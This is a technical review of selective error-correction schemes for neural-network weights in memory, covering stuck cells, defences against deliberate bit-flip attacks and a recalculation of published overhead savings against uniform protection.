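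These tests spread the stuck cells evenly, although Nguyen and colleagues cite measurements of real chips in which whole rows or columns were stuck. The balance between the two stuck values also depends on the physics of the device, so *STAR* (2026) tests unequal mixes as well as its default of equal proportions. It studies memory that stores a weight as an electrical conductance, and sets each faulty weight either to zero or to twice the layer's maximum.

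Memory codes cannot correct permanent faults that affect weights after decoding. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) describes such faults in processors, where a faulty register or wire forces one bit of an FP32 weight to 0 or 1 as the weight passes through.

### One stuck cell and one more flip

A stuck cell that holds the wrong value uses up a SECDED codeword's only correction, and rewriting the data does not restore it. An error in any of the other 71 bits then makes the codeword uncorrectable. At a BER of $10^{-6}$, the probability of such an error is about $7 \times 10^{-5}$, roughly 28,000 times a healthy codeword's probability of failure. Even if only one codeword in 10,000 has such a cell, these codewords cause nearly three times as many failures as all the healthy ones together.

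SECDED detects this double error but can't correct it. A plain Hamming code miscorrects it, and the three-tier code by Mubarik and colleagues can also miscorrect it. They acknowledge that permanent faults increase the risk of miscorrection.

If the memory controller knows which cell is stuck, it can recover the lost capacity without more check bits by decoding the codeword twice, once with a 0 in that cell and once with a 1. If there is one other error, SECDED corrects it when the cell has the right value and reports a double error when it has the wrong one.

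### Deliberate flips

A test against deliberate flips should measure the worst damage that remains possible, however unlikely it would be by chance, rather than average criticality. If a scheme leaves a million bits unprotected and ten of them can each ruin the network, a random flip among those bits has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting one of the ten. That risk may be acceptable for random faults, but an attacker who knows the ten bits needs to flip only one of them to ruin the network.

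An attacker can avoid the code by flipping unprotected bits, or overwhelm it by flipping several bits in one codeword. *SANAI* includes clear cases of the first. When the code covered 10% or 20% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten flips cut the model's MMLU score from 71% to 27%, and the code recovered nothing because the attacked layer was outside the protected set. At 30% coverage, the set included that layer and recovery was exact.

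By default, each codeword covers neighbouring weights. To counter crowding, keyed scattering uses a secret key to decide which weights share a codeword. The encoder uses the key to shuffle the weights' indices, then splits the shuffled list into equal-sized groups, one per codeword. The decoder rebuilds the groups from the same key, so it doesn't need a stored map of the layout.

The table compares the two layouts under the same 500 chosen flips. The code covered 10% of the weights and could correct four flips per codeword.

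| Network and number of classes | Failed codewords, neighbouring | Failed codewords, scattered | Most flips in one codeword, scattered | Accuracy, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 | 22 | 0 | 3 | 94.9% |
| ResNet-50, 10 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18, 100 | 26 | 0 | 2 | 75.5% |
| ResNet-50, 100 | 49 | 0 | 2 | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18, 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 81.9% |

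Scattering prevents crowding but does not help unprotected weights. In the fifth row, the decoder corrected every codeword, but flips in the other 90% of the weights still made the network useless. EfficientNet-B0 also stayed at 10.3% accuracy on the ten-class task, even with a stronger code and no failed codewords. The last row contains an error, since a codeword with at most two flips cannot fail when the code corrects four.

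With neighbouring weights, the first four rows list the same accuracies as with no protection, including 35.00% for ResNet-50. These may be the unprotected results repeated, so the counts of failed codewords are better evidence for scattering than the gain in accuracy.

### How far the scattering bound goes

For an attacker who does not know the key, *SANAI* treats $F$ flips as balls thrown at random into $M$ codewords. If $f_c$ is the number of flips in codeword $c$, the expected maximum is

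$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_c f_c\big] = O\!\left(\frac{F}{M} + \frac{\log M}{\log\log M}\right)$$

This describes how the maximum grows but does not guarantee that it stays below a particular number. For 1,000 codewords that can each correct four flips, the paper estimates that the attacker would need about 400 flips to make one codeword fail, compared with five when neighbouring weights share a codeword. By direct calculation, the chance of at least one failure is 6% at 400 flips and 50% at about 680.

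The bound is weaker for small layers. The paper describes scattering within each layer, so $M$ counts only the codewords in the attacked layer. In a layer with 72 codewords, 100 flips would overload about one codeword on average. The measurements are consistent with this, since the few codewords that still failed in two compact classifiers were all in the final layer, where the flips were concentrated. Scattering weights across layers should help.

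A second guarantee, which needs no key, covers attacks that change only sign bits. In the language-model tests, each codeword covers 12 weights, and the decoder can correct up to 12 flips per codeword. Such an attack can cause at most 12 errors in a codeword, so the decoder always repairs the protected weights. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1,174,405 sign flips left no damage after decoding. The guarantee assumes that the check bits are intact. If all 12 signs in a codeword flip, a single wrong check bit pushes the number of errors over the limit.

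### What the attackers did not know

Some of the simulated attackers knew the code and its limits, but they did not know the key in the cases where the defence succeeded. An experiment on Qwen2-0.5B, whose normal perplexity is 17.65, shows how much the defence depends on keeping the key secret. The table gives perplexity after decoding.

| Errors aimed at overloading codewords | Neighbouring weights | Scattered, key unknown | Scattered, key known |
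|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

The attacker achieved nothing without the key, but with it could destroy the model again, and at 1,300 errors did more damage than with neighbouring weights. The device needs the key whenever it decodes, so it must store the key where an attacker cannot read it. *SANAI* does not claim a cryptographic guarantee.

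None of the reported attacks targets the layers that hold the check bits. The scheme's developers ran every attack, and no independent test appears to have been published. The results are good evidence that scattering stops crowding by an attacker who lacks the key, but they do not establish that the scheme is secure against someone who has studied the whole system.

Detection is a useful second defence because a device that detects tampering can reload clean weights, however many bits are wrong. Javaheripi and Koushanfar compute an eight-bit hash, a short fingerprint, of each chosen layer, reading its weights in a secret order. A change to one weight always changes the hash. Changes to several weights in a layer have a 1 in 256 chance of going undetected. The attacker may know the hash function and which layers it covers, but not the order or the stored hashes. An attacker who knows which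 layers are covered could target the others, so it is safer to hash them all. This adds only one byte per layer, but takes more time.

### Tests before use

A protected model should stay within its accuracy limit in each of these tests, with the decoder running and errors allowed in the check bits as well as the weights:

- **Bursts:** flip two, three and more adjacent cells at every starting position, using the memory's real physical layout.
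- **Stuck cells:** test cells stuck at 0 and at 1 separately, then in the proportions expected from the hardware, including whole rows and columns.
- **Stuck cells with new flips:** give some codewords a stuck cell that holds the wrong value, then add random flips at the expected BER and count the miscorrections.
- **Unprotected bits:** let a simulated attacker who knows exactly what the code covers choose the flips, and judge the model by the worst result.
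- **Crowded codewords:** repeat the attack with the layout known, first without the key and then with it, and record how many flips it takes to break the limit.
- **Recovery:** trigger errors that the code can detect but not correct, and confirm that the device zeroes or reloads the affected weights.

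## Compare the result with uniform protection

A scheme that passes these tests is worth using only if it adds less overhead than protecting every bit. Published savings range from 14% to 79%, but the studies measure different things against different baselines. Some of the savings come mostly from a weak baseline, and a plain uniform code can sometimes match them.

### Rules for a fair comparison

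Both designs should be tested on the same task at the same BER, with the same tolerated loss of accuracy. The BER is easy to get wrong when the formats differ. Hassan and Rehman flipped as many bits in their 16-bit weights as in the FP32 originals. The 16-bit network has half as many bits, so its BER was twice as high, which made the test harder on their own format.

Both versions should also have the same chance of a decoding failure across the whole network, not per codeword. At a BER of 1%, the BCH code that Huang and colleagues use for FP32 weights should fail on about two codewords in 10,000. ResNet-18 fills about 55,700 codewords if the code covers every bit, and 11 of them would fail on average. With learned masks it fills about 9,900, and two would fail on average. A single failed codeword can leave several weights with a flipped 128s bit, so both versions need a somewhat stronger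 code than the published one, and the uniform version needs a slightly stronger code than the masked version.

The overheads of codes with very different strengths should not be compared directly. Rahaman and Bhunia write that coding every bit takes 12% to 20% of memory. Their own selective code has a similar overhead, with check bits equal to 18% of the weight bits, yet covers only a fifth of an ordinary ResNet-18's weights. It is a much stronger code, however, adding 84 check bits to every 43 data bits because it has to work at a BER of 6%. At that rate, a 72-bit SECDED codeword contains more than four flips on average, so SECDED, with its 12.5% overhead, would be useless.

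Finally, the comparison has to include the map of protected bits, the decoder, the bandwidth and the energy. The map alone can reverse a result. Rahaman and Bhunia also store ResNet-50 in a mixed format, in which the most sensitive weights keep eight bits and the others get six, four or three. The network then averages 3.29 bits per weight and classifies 77.2% of images correctly, compared with 74.4% in a plain 3-bit format. But that average excludes the map of each weight's width, which by their account adds about one bit per weight after compression, for a total of about 4.3 bits. A plain 4-bit format needs no map and reaches 78.4%.

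The next table gives the main results. Some of the uniform figures follow from the size of the code, not from a published test.

| Study and case | What it measures | Uniform | Unequal | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, FP32 ResNet-18, BER 1% | Redundancy | 21.9% | 3.9% | Decoder, energy |
| Peng and colleagues, FP32 VDCNN, BER 1% | Redundancy | 21.9% | 2.0% | Decoder, energy |
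| Traiola and colleagues, 32-bit fixed-point LeNet-5 | Check bits and flags | 18.75% | 3.9% | Code for the flags |
| Same study, 8-bit LeNet-5 | Check bits and flags | 50% | 13.1% | Code for the flags |
| Hassan and Rehman, 16-bit word | Check bits per word | 6 | 5 | – |
| Same study | Encoder and decoder logic | 100% | 70% at best | Format conversion |
| Mubarik and colleagues, 128-bit word | Check bits per word | 9 | 8 | Tags |
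| Same study | Encoder and decoder area | 100% | 72% | Routing circuit |
| Same study, BF16 | Read energy | 100% | About 83% | Level shifters |
| Xie and colleagues, BF16 exponents only | Decoder circuitry | 100% | About 50% | – |
| Same study, BER $10^{-4}$, 256-byte codewords | Useful bandwidth | 90.4% | 98.2% | Check bytes on each chunk |

The table omits schemes that store their check bits inside the weights, because these reduce precision instead of adding memory. The only exception is the 16-bit format by Hassan and Rehman.

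### Where the ResNet-18 saving comes from

The best-known result from Huang and colleagues is that learned masks cut redundancy by 14.3% relative to a scheme that was already selective. Adding uniform protection to the comparison splits the saving into two steps, first from uniform protection to the selective scheme and then from that scheme to learned masks.

| Bits protected in FP32 ResNet-18 | Redundancy | Check bits |
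|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 21.9% | 10.2 MB |
| The same leading bits in every layer | 4.5% | 2.1 MB |
| Learned masks | 3.9% | 1.8 MB |

Leaving the low bits unprotected accounts for 96% of the total saving and needs no search. In VDCNN, the news classifier that Peng and colleagues tested, this step cuts redundancy from 21.9% to 5.5%, and the learned masks then cut it to 2.0%. The search therefore contributes more in VDCNN, but still only 18% of the total saving.

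The proportions reverse for CLIP with 8-bit weights. Coding every bit with the ideal code would add 8.8% redundancy, and protecting the same seven leading bits in every layer adds 7.6%. Learned selection reduces this to 4.3%. About three-quarters of the total reduction comes from treating the layers differently, because few bits of an 8-bit weight can go unprotected in every layer.

A more efficient code could reduce overhead more than a better mask. With an ideal code, protecting the seven leading bits of every weight in ResNet-18 would require 1.9% overhead, about half the 3.9% that the learned masks require with the BCH code. No practical code of this length is ideal, but one that closed half the gap between the BCH code and the ideal code would reduce the overhead of protecting those seven bits to 3.4%.

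The FP32 baseline also wastes memory, since most of the bits that selective protection leaves unprotected do not need to be stored. The next table shows the total storage per weight at a BER of 1%, with the BCH codes that Huang and colleagues use.

| Format and protection | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|
| FP32, every bit coded | 39.0 |
| FP32, learned masks | 33.2 |
| BF16, every bit coded | 19.5 |
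| 8-bit, every bit coded | 9.7 |

Converting the network to BF16 and coding every bit takes 41% less memory than selectively protecting the FP32 version. BF16 has the same exponent bits as FP32, and networks usually tolerate the conversion well. Selective protection should therefore be compared with uniform protection of the shortest format that preserves accuracy. Mubarik and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by compressing the weights first and then protecting the remaining bits unequally.

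### Recalculating the 79% saving

Traiola and colleagues report that protecting only critical parameters saves up to 79% of the memory that conventional error correction needs. Their conventional scheme gives each weight its own Hamming code, which adds more overhead than coding larger blocks. An 8-bit weight needs four check bits, an overhead of 50%, while SECDED on 64-bit words adds 12.5% regardless of the weight format.

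The selective scheme needs check bits for the critical weights and a one-bit flag for every weight. Together they add up as follows.

| Format | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 | Separate code for every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 13.1% | 16.6% | 18.75% |
| 32-bit fixed-point | 3.9% | 4.8% | 18.75% |
| 16-bit fixed-point | 6.6% | 8.9% | 31.25% |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 13.1% | 15.0% | 50% |

The 8-bit and FP32 versions save nothing compared with ordinary SECDED. The 16-bit version saves between a quarter and a half, and the 32-bit fixed-point version saves over 60%. Traiola and colleagues assume that a code protects the flags but do not count its check bits. If that code were SECDED, its check bits would add another 1.6% in the 8-bit case and 0.4% in the 32-bit cases.

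A Hamming code on each 8-bit weight can correct up to eight flips in 64 data bits, as long as they fall in different weights. For the same amount of data, two flips are about five times less likely to land in one codeword than with SECDED, but when they do, the Hamming code miscorrects them, while SECDED detects them. The study injects only one flip at a time, which either code always corrects, so its tests don't justify the overhead of the stronger, per-weight code.

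The 8-bit version fails mainly because its flags alone take 12.5%. Only about 1.2% of the weights in LeNet-5 are critical, so listing their positions instead would take 2.3% and bring the total to 2.9%. The same change would not help ResNet-18, where 5% of the weights are critical and each position takes 24 bits.

The problem with the FP32 version is that it codes a whole weight if even one bit is critical, which means coding 53% of the weights in LeNet-5 and 72% in ResNet-18. Coding three chosen bit positions in every weight, with SECDED on 64-bit groups, would add 1.2% to storage and need no flags.

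### Why short codewords save little

The number of SECDED check bits grows with the logarithm of the number of bits they protect. If the memory word has a fixed size, leaving some of its bits bare shortens the codeword but barely reduces the check bits. For a word with 128 data bits:

| Data bits protected | Check bits |
|---|---|
| 121–128 | 9 |
| 58–120 | 8 |
| 27–57 | 7 |

Leaving eight bits unprotected saves one check bit. Saving a second would require leaving another 63 bits unprotected, more than half of the word in total.

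Long codes for high error rates, by contrast, need check bits roughly in proportion to the number of bits they protect, so leaving half of those bits unprotected saves about half of the check bits. This is because the number of flips in a codeword is proportional to its length, and a BCH code with 8,191-bit codewords needs up to 13 check bits for each flip it can correct. *Repair Brain Damage* makes a related argument against short codes, that each corrects only a fixed number of errors however large the network is. The code it proposes, built from linear equations on the weights, scales with the network but takes more computation to decode.

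A designer can avoid the logarithm by filling each short codeword with protected bits from more weights. SECDED on 64-bit groups of sign and exponent bits gives BF16 weights a redundancy of 7.0%. However, SECDED on plain 128-bit words has the same redundancy and covers every bit. Each codeword contains bits from about seven weights in the first scheme and eight in the second. At a BER of $10^{-6}$, the two schemes compare as follows for a model with 8 billion weights.

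| | Sign and exponent, 64-bit groups | Every bit, 128-bit words |
|---|---|---|
| Check bits | 9 billion | 9 billion |
| Codewords with two or more flips | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| Wrong bits in uncoded fractions | 56,000 | 0 |

For the same memory, selective protection gives fewer failures among the important bits, while uniform protection corrects nearly all the errors in the fractions. Selective protection is better if a failed codeword does serious damage and the fraction errors are harmless.

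Hassan and Rehman's 16-bit format uses a code that corrects single flips and bursts of two or three adjacent flips. To correct these errors everywhere in a 16-bit word, the decoder would need six check bits to distinguish 46 cases: 16 single flips, 15 pairs, 14 triples and no error. Their code uses five because it leaves the three lowest fraction bits unprotected and corrects bursts only among the most critical bits and the check bits.

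The saved bit stores data, so the word holds 11 data bits instead of 10. But uniform protection could fit in the same 16 bits by dropping the lowest fraction bit, and errors in that bit hardly mattered in the paper's own fault injections. The clearer gain is that the circuit needs up to 30% less logic for encoding and decoding. Compressing the weights to 11 bits reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in six combinations of network and task.

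### The 128-bit word that always takes 136 bits

Mubarik and colleagues report error-correction savings of 37.5% to 62.5%. These figures are the share of bits that the code skips, such as six of the 16 bits in FP16. Memory use does not fall by nearly that much, because the hardware always stores eight check bits with each 128-bit word, for a total of 136 bits in every format and at every setting.

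The design takes 136 bits, 5.6% less than the 144 bits needed for the usual arrangement of two 64-bit SECDED words. But uniform SECDED on the full 128 bits takes only 137. Seven of the eight saved bits therefore come from using a longer codeword, and only one comes from leaving fraction bits unprotected.

The percentage saving in circuit area is larger. In a 130-nanometre process, the unequal design's encoder and decoder take 17,895 square micrometres, compared with 24,780 for the uniform version, a reduction of 27.8%. The unequal design also needs a circuit to route bits to the right tier, which takes 2,546 square micrometres. If the 17,895 figure does not include this circuit, the reduction falls to about 17.5%.

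With the scaling that Mubarik and colleagues use, the 27.8% saving in decoder area is about 50 square micrometres at 7 nanometres. Splitting a 64-kilobyte memory into two voltage regions adds about 1,200 square micrometres. Both areas are tiny on a modern chip, but if each memory block has its own decoder, the split takes roughly 25 times as much area as the smaller decoder saves, so the two-voltage design is worthwhile only if it saves enough energy, which is uncertain.

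The unequal design nearly matches uniform protection on decoder failures. For an 8-megabyte memory exposed to ordinary radiation, Mubarik and colleagues estimate 0.005 uncorrectable failures per billion hours with the unequal design, compared with 0.004 for uniform SECDED and 64,000 with no code. However, they count every flip in the uncoded memory as a failure but leave out flips in the unequal design's unprotected fraction bits. With five unprotected bits in each BF16 number, about 20,000 such flips would occur per billion hours, so the comparison is fair only if all of them are harmless.

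### Errors left in an 8-billion-weight model

The number of errors that unequal protection leaves uncorrected and the memory it can save both depend on the BER. A BF16 model with 8 billion weights has 56 billion fraction bits. The table gives the expected number of flips if all the fraction bits are unprotected, the minimum redundancy that any code would need to protect every bit reliably, and how much of that redundancy would be saved by leaving the fraction bits unprotected.

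| BER | Flips in the fraction bits | Minimum redundancy, every bit | Most that bare fractions can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 56 | Under 0.0001% | Under 0.0001% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 56,000 | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 56 million | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 560 million | 8.8% | 3.8% |

At a BER of $10^{-9}$, 56 weights out of 8 billion would each be off by at most half their value, which is very unlikely to matter. But protecting them takes almost no extra storage if the memory can use long codewords. SECDED on blocks of 16,384 data bits adds 0.1%, and the chance that any block in the model has two flips is about one in 1,000. Selective protection can save much more when the memory has to use short codewords, because their overhead is high regardless of the error rate.

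At a BER of $10^{-3}$, about 0.7% of the weights have a wrong fraction bit. In tests by Xie and colleagues, errors at this rate reduced language models' accuracy by up to 3.2% of its normal value on PIQA and 6.0% on MMLU. A BCH code with 8,191-bit codewords that corrects 25 flips would fail on fewer than one codeword in a million and have a redundancy of about 4.1%. Leaving the fractions unprotected would reduce that redundancy by 1.8 percentage points. Losing up to 6% of a model's accuracy to save less than 2% of its memory is a poor trade. A stronger reason to leave the fractions unprotected at this BER is that it frees bandwidth and shrinks the decoder, which has to keep up with several terabytes per second.

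### Do narrow formats leave any bits to spare?

Mubarik and colleagues argue that unequal protection does not apply to numbers stored in FP8 or FP4, because these formats have so few fraction bits that none can safely be left unprotected. They add that compression removes redundant bits, so each remaining bit matters more. They propose keeping full protection on narrow weights and using unequal protection for the running sums, which stay in wide formats.

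The BF16 results give the argument some support. The most sensitive image generators needed protection for the top three fraction bits, and a common FP8 format has only three fraction bits. But most of the language models stayed within the limit when any single BF16 fraction bit flipped, including the top three. The fault injections also covered only FP16, BF16 and FP32, and mostly tested intermediate results.

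Some bits in a narrow format matter far more than others, even if every bit matters. The usual FP4 format has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, and can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. If all 16 bit patterns are equally common, the expected squared error divides among the bits much as it does in INT4.

| Bit, from the top | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|
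| First | 75% | 70% |
| Second | 19% | 20% |
| Third | 5% | 8% |
| Fourth | 1% | 3% |

A bit position can also be left unprotected even if flipping it in every weight at once would harm the network. Rounding a weight to INT4 causes an average squared error of about $1/12$, or 0.083, in units of the squared quantization step. At a BER of $10^{-3}$, random flips add 0.085, which roughly doubles the total. A code that corrected every error in the top two bits would cut the added error to 0.005, or 6% of the rounding error. The average can hide rare collapses in accuracy, but it suggests that the lower two bits of an INT4 weight can often go without a code.

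Fault injections by Traiola and colleagues gave a similar result. In FP32 ResNet-18, 8.4% of the bits were critical, meaning that flipping one reduced accuracy by more than half a percentage point. In the 8-bit version, 4.2% were critical. That is 2.7 critical bits per weight in FP32 and 0.34 in the 8-bit version, so the remaining bits did not become more critical on average. The 32-bit fixed-point version complicates this result because it had 1.5 critical bits per weight, although its top eight bits have the same place values as those of the 8-bit version. The networks were trained separately, which may explain part of the difference.

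Other comparisons of formats suggest that compressing weights to integers itself helps protect them. Bacellar and colleagues rank integer weights as more resilient than floating-point ones, and one-bit weights as the most resilient. With only one bit per weight, a designer can vary protection between weights or layers but not between bits within a weight. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found that language models recovered best from faults when they used quantised integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16, though it tested faults in computation.

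Rahaman and Bhunia ran the most direct test of unequal protection below four bits, using deliberate attacks on their format with 3.29 bits per weight. When they protected only the most sensitive 1% of weights, a ResNet-18 with ten classes fell to 14% accuracy after 100 chosen bit flips, because at three bits nearly every weight has a sign bit that is dangerous to flip. They then added a code for the sign bit of every weight and spread each codeword over random addresses. This code took 0.19 bits per weight, and the network kept 94% accuracy after 300 flips and 90% after 500. Protecting every bit at the same rate would take about 0.6 bits per weight.

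Larger tasks were much harder to protect. On a task with 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 fell to 8% accuracy after 100 flips with the same protection. It needed a stronger sign code and more full-width weights to keep 59% accuracy after 500 flips. This brought the total to 4.09 bits per weight, 24% more than the unprotected format. The changes that made the format harder to attack also lowered its error-free accuracy from 77.2% to 71.8%. These totals again leave out the map of weight widths, and the attack tests modelled the effect of the codes instead of running a decoder.

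The estimate in *SANAI* that INT4 weights lack room for check bits applies only when those bits are stored inside the weights. If the memory has separate space for check bits, SECDED on the top two bits of each INT4 weight would add 6.25% storage overhead, half the usual amount, provided the hardware can gather the protected bits into full codewords.

Narrow formats also store scale factors, which are an obvious target for stronger protection. If every 128 INT4 weights share a 16-bit scale, protecting only the scales with SECDED would add about 0.4% to the model's size.
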